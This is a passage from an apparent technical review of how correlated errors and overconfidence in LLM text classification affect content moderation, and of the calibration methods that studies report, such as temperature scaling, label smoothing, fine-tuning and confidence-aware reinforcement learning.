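Models that were further apart by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar accuracy. A group gave no answer unless at least three members agreed, so some of the avoided mistakes probably became unanswered questions. This could be useful to the moderator's team, which could send the unanswered posts to a reviewer.

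Similarity also biases the scores when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine chat models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A team that uses one chat model to estimate another's error rate on posts is therefore likely to underestimate it.

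### Ambiguous texts and wrong reference labels

Some of the errors that models appear to share in text annotation come from the texts or the reference labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 165 crowd workers labelled the same texts using the same written instructions. The models disagreed with one another most on texts that also divided the researchers. Clarifying the instructions for an underspecified task increased agreement among the humans and between humans and models.

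Disagreement among models therefore helps find ambiguous posts and unclear rules, but it can't reveal a post that every model misreads in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues don't define a single correct label for every text, so their main comparisons measure agreement and don't show how often models make the same mistake.

Kohli's data give a rough idea of how much ambiguity can correlate errors. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 available, and found between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. By the formula, this implies an average error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between human labels, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between models. The draws for each item were independent, so all of the human correlation comes from some items being harder than others. If the items affect models about as much as they affect people, ambiguity explains about half of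 the correlation between models on AlphaNLI and about a fifth on MNLI.

This comparison favours people, because their majority defines the correct label and random draws break up individuals' consistent leanings. But the models' errors were also strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of people agreed, with nine judges worth only 2.67 votes. A shared label preference seems to be part of the reason. When all nine models were wrong about an MNLI item, 51% of the confusions were wrong choices of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that label.

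If a reference label is simply wrong and two models both label the post correctly, the test counts a shared error. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 texts on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had disagreed with the annotators, and found that a significant share of the models' "errors" were mistakes by the annotators. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian law test were also flawed. A few referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

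A small number of wrong references can create a large correlation. Suppose two models make independent mistakes on posts with two labels, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong:

| Each model's true error rate | Measured error rate | Measured error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.6% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.74 |

The errors of more accurate models appear more alike, even though the errors are independent in every row. This could explain part of the trend with accuracy on tests where models get nearly every question right, but it can't explain much of the trend among models that still get a large share of the questions wrong.

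Over-flagging is a likely source of shared errors on hate speech. In Kotte's tests, Mistral Instruct wrongly flagged 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets and Qwen2.5 Instruct wrongly flagged 53.3%. These rates add up to 113.7%, so the two models must have made the same mistake on at least 13.7% of these tweets. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be 32%.

### Does post-training make the errors more alike?

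Chat models could make the same mistakes because they were trained on much the same internet text, in which case their base models would make those mistakes too. Post-training could also make their errors more alike. Developers may use similar instruction data, often written by the same few chat models, as in Tülu 3, and raters hired by different companies may prefer similar answers.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in an appendix to Goel and colleagues' paper. They calculated CAPA for pairs of base models and for the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. One of the models, Falcon3 Mamba, has a different architecture from the others:

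| Pair of models | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Falcon3 7B | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Similarity rose in all five pairs. Across the larger set of models, similarity also increased more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the models on similar instruction datasets, but didn't test this.

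CAPA could have increased without the tuned models getting more of the same questions wrong. It rises when two models that favour the same answers become more confident, and greater confidence is the best-documented effect of post-training. Tuning may also have made the models more accurate, and more accurate models tend to score as more alike. The five pairs involve only four models, so their results are not independent.

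How confidence affects shared errors depends on how a team obtains its labels. Suppose two base models each give the wrong label a probability of 60% on an ambiguous post. If the team samples one label from each model, both are wrong 36% of the time. If post-training raises the probability to 99%, both are wrong 98% of the time. But if the team always takes the most likely label, both models are wrong every time, before and after post-training.

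Research on the diversity of model replies suggests that post-training can bring out preferences the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models to generate 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The replies were already very similar in meaning after SFT and became only slightly more similar after DPO and RLVR.

Fortier and colleagues then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, which included metaphors but none about the five topics they planned to test. The tuned model still tended to use particular images for most of the topics, such as a river for time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich didn't make the model use that comparison, and "river" still appeared in 48% of its metaphors about time. The model used an implausible comparison only when the tuning data included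 five to seven copies of the example.

If base models from different developers have similar latent preferences, tuning could make their answers converge even when the tuning data is unrelated. The experiment doesn't test this, because it measured the variety of one model's replies, not the errors that different models share. The amount of narrowing also varies between models. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten replies to a question fell into an average of 9.3 groups for the base Qwen3 14B and 3.6 for the tuned one, but 7.9 for a tuned Mistral 7B.

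Post-training can also make models less alike. Zephyr and Mistral Instruct are both based on versions of Mistral 7B, but in Kotte's tests Zephyr wrongly flagged less than half as many tweets, so it must have avoided many of Mistral Instruct's errors.

Studies of finished chat models can't separate these causes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro names overlapping training data, RLHF and similar architectures as possible reasons but doesn't test them. The figure also can't be compared with the correlations between labelling errors, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so both forecasters' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters toss separate coins to choose between 40% and 60%, and half the events happen. Their errors would have a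 correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are unrelated.

None of these studies settles whether post-training makes models share more errors. For a direct test, researchers would give the same texts to base models from several developers and to the tuned versions of those models. They would calculate the error correlation from each model's most likely label, so that higher confidence alone couldn't change the result. They would also have to compare pairs with similar accuracy, check the reference labels, and make sure the base models were performing the intended task. The public leaderboard records that Goel and colleagues used contain many base and tuned versions, so researchers could do much of this for exam questions without running any models.

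Finding out why chat models make similar mistakes would require new training runs. Researchers could tune two base models on each of two instruction datasets, which gives four chat models. If models that share only the instruction data make more similar errors than models that share neither the data nor the base, the instruction data contributes to the similarity. Comparing models that share only a base would show the effect of pretraining in the same way. Repeating the experiment with two sets of preference data would test the role of the raters.

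## What restores calibration, and what does it cost?

The repairs a team can use depend on how much of the model it can see and change. A team that sees only written replies can present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. A team that also sees label probabilities can correct a label bias or, if it has some labelled posts, use temperature scaling. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights. Some repairs change the reward, so only those who run the reinforcement learning can use them.

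### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, which practitioners usually choose to give the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples. With two labels, it turns a confidence of p into a confidence p_T given by

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=\frac1T\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model labels posts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right. The best temperature T is about 2.1, which lowers 95% to 80%. The same T lowers 99% to 90% and 70% to 60%.

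Scaling never changes accuracy or, with two labels, AUROC. If reviewers check the 2,000 least confident labels out of 10,000, they see the same posts before and after scaling. The team gains only a better estimate of how many of the other 8,000 labels are wrong.

The method needs few labelled examples because it sets a single number. If a team labels 200 posts and the model classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is about 3 points, which is small compared with an overconfidence of 15 points.

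Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that their RLHF model looked badly calibrated. Temperature scaling largely fixed the problem on several tests when they divided the model's logits by 2.5. For one temperature to work on all of these tests, RLHF must have sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar factor on each. Temperature scaling removed only about half of the calibration error in the later chat models that Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested.

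### One temperature for several tasks

A temperature that suits one task can be wrong for another. Suppose the same model also sorts posts by topic with 95% confidence and gets 93% of the topics right. The temperature of 2.1 from the hate-speech task would lower its confidence to 80%, so the model would go from 2 points overconfident to 13 points underconfident.

How much of the benefit carries over seems to depend on how similar the tasks are. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on exam questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, then tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. ECE fell for all four models, by 12% (OLMo 2 7B) to 74% (Vicuna 7B).

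A harder test comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They fitted temperatures for the same four models on Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice exams. They also proposed a training method called CALM, which gives each token y its own temperature τ and shift l:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(z_y/\tau_y+l_y\big)$$

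Here z is the token's logit. CALM is a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation trains the model's weights with cross-entropy. The outer one adjusts the shifts and temperatures to make predictions on held-out inputs less certain. Without the inner objective, the outer one would push the model towards complete uncertainty.

| Model | ECE, untreated | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, temperature from exams | ECE, CALM from Alpaca | Accuracy change with CALM |
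|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | −2.4 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | +0.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | −8.2 |

Temperatures fitted on Alpaca worsened calibration for two models and improved it for two, and the average ECE stayed at about 0.17. CALM trained only on Alpaca did much better on average, but temperatures fitted on exam questions beat it for every model and did not reduce accuracy. Even when CALM also trained on exam questions, its average ECE was 0.138, compared with 0.042 for temperature scaling. A moderation team that can label a few hundred of its own posts should therefore try temperature scaling first.

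CALM also has drawbacks that its ECE doesn't show. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy, so accuracy could fall by up to a fifth. After training on Alpaca, the Llama model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 72.8% to 67.0%. ECE also varied noticeably between training runs for both Llama and Mistral. On open-ended trivia, where the team measured confidence by agreement among samples, CALM lowered average ECE from 0.085 to 0.067 on a dataset it had not trained on. They don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether CALM makes wrong answers easier to find.

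### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Developers who do their own instruction tuning can try to prevent overconfidence with label smoothing. Ordinary SFT trains the model towards a probability of 1 for each token in the example answer. Label smoothing moves a share β of that target to an even split over the whole vocabulary V:

$$\text{target}(v)=(1-\beta)\,\mathbf 1[v=y]+\frac{\beta}{|V|}$$

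With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the target is 0.9 for the right token and about 0.0000004 for each other token. A model that matched this target exactly would still have a normalised label probability above 99.99%, because normalising over the labels excludes nearly all the probability that smoothing moves to other tokens. The benefit for classification probably has another source. Smoothing stops rewarding a wider gap between the right token's logit and another token's once the gap reaches about 15, and this may keep the gaps smaller on new questions too.

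Huang, Lu and Zeng tested smoothing on nine combinations of model and tuning data. On average, it lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.171 to 0.044 and left accuracy at 59.2%. ECE also fell on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. None of the tuning sets was built for these tests, so the improvement isn't limited to tasks the models were tuned for. Huang, Lu and Zeng don't report AUROC.

Smoothing helped less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than in the one with 8 billion. According to Huang, Lu and Zeng, a model with a large vocabulary and short internal vectors can't easily become very confident, so there is less overconfidence to remove. Smoothing also uses a lot of memory, because the loss involves every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary implementation needed 28 GB for 8,192 tokens, while Huang, Lu and Zeng's version needs 1.2 GB.

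They did not then apply DPO or reinforcement learning, which could sharpen the probabilities again. Smoothing also worked less well on models that had already been through preference training. When Jin and colleagues used it to train on exam questions, all four of their models lost about 14 points on the general benchmarks. On open-ended trivia, smoothing gave Vicuna an ECE of 1.0, which is only possible if the model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question and that answer is always wrong, so the training must have broken the model.

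### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues apply what they call calibration-aware fine-tuning to a finished chat model. Its basic form is SFT on exam questions with the correct letter as the answer, so the loss is −log π(y|x). They tried adding a term for calibration error but left it out because it made little difference. A second version also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy much further, and includes the calibration term. This term sorts the questions into bins by confidence and pulls the confidence in each bin towards the accuracy there. If the model is right on 30 of the 40 questions it answers with 90% to 100% confidence, the term pulls its confidence on all 40 towards 75%. When trained on this term alone, the model ended up guessing, with almost no ECE and 25% accuracy.

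Xiao and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. Here are the averages over their four models, calculated from the published results:

| Method | Accuracy, same datasets | ECE, same datasets | Classwise error, same datasets | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0.174 | 0.093 | 68.1% | 0.118 |
| Temperature scaling | 57.8% | 0.080 | 0.039 | 68.1% | 0.076 |
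| Label smoothing | 60.4% | 0.150 | 0.073 | 65.8% | 0.086 |
| Fine-tuning, basic | 60.0% | 0.045 | 0.067 | 72.8% | 0.042 |
| Fine-tuning, second version | 77.9% | 0.083 | 0.073 | 72.2% | 0.075 |

Basic fine-tuning lowered the individual models' ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. It also worked well on ARC, although ARC resembles the training questions. Temperature scaling did better on classwise error, so it may suit a team that needs a probability for every label better. Fine-tuning didn't seem to harm the models as assistants. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' replies to the original models' replies in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

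Xiao and colleagues explain the results with an accuracy threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold can become better calibrated without losing accuracy. They argue that perfect calibration is impossible above the threshold, where they place the second version.

This threshold can't be a limit on ECE in general. A model that is right on 78% of questions could give every answer a confidence of 78%, which would bring its ECE to zero without changing any answers. The theory assumes that a model can represent any distribution, so it should allow this one. Xiao and colleagues more likely observed a limit of their training method. Temperature scaling might well have reduced the second version's ECE, but they don't report trying it.

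The main result has also not held up well in a later test. In 2026, Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, applied calibration-aware fine-tuning to the same four models. After training on exam questions, all four had an ECE of about 0.24, and for three of them this was worse than without the fine-tuning.

Heavier training could explain the difference. In the first study, the basic version raised accuracy on familiar questions by 1 to 4 points, while in the second the gains were 5 to 12 points. The later models may have fitted their training questions so closely that near-certainty was justified on those questions but not on the test questions. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar rise in ECE when they trained for more epochs. A team that uses this repair should therefore measure ECE on held-out posts during training and stop when it starts to rise.

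### Training on the model's own correct outputs

Fine-tuning on someone else's answers can damage skills that the model learned through reinforcement learning. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the reference solutions to grade-school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. They then trained it only on correct solutions it had written itself, a form of self-distillation, and accuracy rose to 94.6%. They also used the model's own correct answers for trivia.

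This SFT cut ECE by almost four fifths and did better than GRPO and DPO on the average of seven tasks. Unlike temperature scaling with two labels, it also raised AUROC, which made wrong answers easier to find. One reason may be that the training data included examples of judging whether an answer is right, and Xie and colleagues used the same kind of judgement to measure confidence on maths and trivia. They tested the model on the tasks it was trained on, so the results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to new ones.

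Their document retrieval experiment shows how the improvement could make a review threshold more useful. The model answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few confidence scores fell between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

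If posts behaved like trivia questions, a moderation team could set the threshold so that the number of reviews matched its staff. The separation at a fixed workload improved less. When the model looked up about a fifth of the questions, its accuracy rose by 7.9 points before SFT and 8.3 points after, although it looked up slightly fewer questions after SFT.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Those who control the reward can try to stop reinforcement learning from causing overconfidence in the first place. Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO, both aimed at reward models that favour high confidence scores. One retrains the reward model R to prefer a high score h on chosen answers y_c and a low score l on rejected answers y_r:

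$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

The other change leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The software removes the stated confidence s from the reply, gets a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares it with a running average Δ of past rewards:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

If the average is 2 and an answer scores 3, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 3.8, while stating 10% lowers it to 2.2. If the answer scores only 1, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.2. Neither method needs an answer key, because both use the reward model's score as a proxy for correctness.

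The adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best confidence to state is always 0% or 100%. A slightly better than average answer gets the highest reward when the model states 100%, even if the answer has only a 60% chance of being right. The formula therefore encourages the model to separate good answers from bad ones, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, because it doesn't reward the model for stating 60%.

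The averages below cover six datasets on maths, science, common sense, truthfulness, counting and professional knowledge. They are for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% |

ECE fell and accuracy hardly changed, but confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For Mistral 7B, the retrained reward model lowered ECE from 0.401 to 0.327, but AUROC also fell, from 0.540 to 0.516. The models kept most of their quality as assistants. The two Llama versions scored 8.05 and 7.87 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO. The preference training used general prompts, so these datasets fairly test the models on unfamiliar tasks.

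Ma and colleagues use a reward based on correct answers instead. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer, followed by a confidence. The reasoning tokens earn the usual reward for a correct answer. The confidence tokens earn a separate reward, which is higher the closer the stated confidence is to a target:

$$\text{target}=\lambda\,(\text{share of the group that is right})+(1-\lambda)\,(1\text{ if this answer is right, else }0)$$

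Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question, six are right, and λ is 0.5. The target is 0.875 for each right answer and 0.375 for each wrong one. Each reward affects only its own tokens, so the model can't raise its confidence reward by changing its reasoning.

They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and averaged its results over five maths benchmarks, using stated confidence:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
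|---|---|---|
| None added | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, one reward for answer and confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO also greatly improved separation. On AIME 2024, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.556 for GRPO, though these figures are uncertain because AIME has few questions. RLCR reduced ECE nearly as much as DCPO without separate rewards. Ma and colleagues stress that RLCR lowers accuracy, and point to AIME 2024, where it scored 32.8% compared with 40.0% for GRPO. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its accuracy is only about 1 point lower.

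Their theory assumes a proper scoring rule, but the confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which isn't one. In the example above, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by always stating 87.5%, the target for three quarters of its answers, even though it would be right only 75% of the time. When trained and tested on code, DCPO also reduced average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175 with no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues didn't test it on classification or on tasks unlike its training data.

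### Reinforcement learning for classifiers

When a model reasons before it gives a label, restoring calibration may require acting directly on the label's probability. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced Qwen3's reasoning about a prompt with reasoning that had led to the opposite label on another example. On moderation prompts, the model switched its label in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave the new label a probability close to 1. The probability therefore reflected which label the reasoning supported, not how likely that label was to be correct.

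They used GRPO for the reasoning and a separate cross-entropy loss for the label token. If the label is right, the loss trains the model towards full confidence. If it is wrong, the target is an even split over the K possible labels. The training examples came from OpenAI Moderation or from CommonsenseQA. XSTest and OpenBookQA are the corresponding unfamiliar tests, and these are averages over three model sizes:

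| Test | GRPO: accuracy, ECE | Calibration-aware GRPO: accuracy, ECE | SFT: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 | 86.5%, 0.042 |
| XSTest | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 | 83.0%, 0.090 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 | 76.3%, 0.074 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 | 86.9%, 0.046 |

The new loss reduced ECE on all four tests and kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy. SFT was still better calibrated on three of the four, and its targets may explain why. Suppose the model is right on a fraction a of similar posts. The new loss is lowest at a confidence of

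$$c=a+\frac{1-a}{K}$$

Even perfect training would leave an ECE equal to the error rate divided by the number of labels. With two labels and an accuracy of 75%, for example, the best confidence is 87.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. On OpenAI Moderation the remaining ECE would be about 0.056, most of the 0.076 that Yaldiz and colleagues measured. Temperature scaling could remove much of this error, and they report that their method tended to give the best calibration when combined with repairs after training. Their main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether the new confidences separate right labels from wrong ones.

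*ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies all the stages of RLHF to text classifiers, and seems to contradict the view that reinforcement learning harms calibration. It trains a classifier with SFT, then turns the labelled data into preference rankings. For a sentence labelled "positive", that label ranks first, followed by "very positive" and "neutral", with "very negative" last. A reward model learns these rankings, and PPO trains the classifier against it, with a KL penalty.

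They tested models such as BERT, RoBERTa and Qwen3 on eight tasks, including sentiment, news topics and faults in code. Compared with SFT alone, the full pipeline lowered average ECE on every task, by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the seven tasks where they report it. For Qwen3 on an emotion dataset, ECE fell from 6.8% to 5.1% and accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.6%.

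Reinforcement learning on preferences therefore doesn't have to make calibration worse. But the result may be compatible with the idea that rewards sharpen probabilities, because some of these classifiers seem to have been underconfident to begin with. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so

$$\text{ECE}\le 1-\text{accuracy}$$

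On news topics, the five models had an average error rate of 6.3% after SFT but an average ECE of 7.6%. If Xu and colleagues calculated ECE in the standard way, overconfidence alone could not make it exceed the error rate, so some of the calibration error must have been underconfidence, which raising confidence would have reduced. On other tasks, such as five-way sentiment, accuracy was too low for this comparison to show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

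The models also differ from chat models in having an added output layer with one score per class, so they assign no probability to a preamble or a synonym of the label. Xu and colleagues started from classifiers already trained on the task for ten epochs, not from a calibrated base model. Their main results include neither AUROC nor tests on unfamiliar data, so ClaHF is better evidence about training a dedicated classifier than about repairing a chat model.
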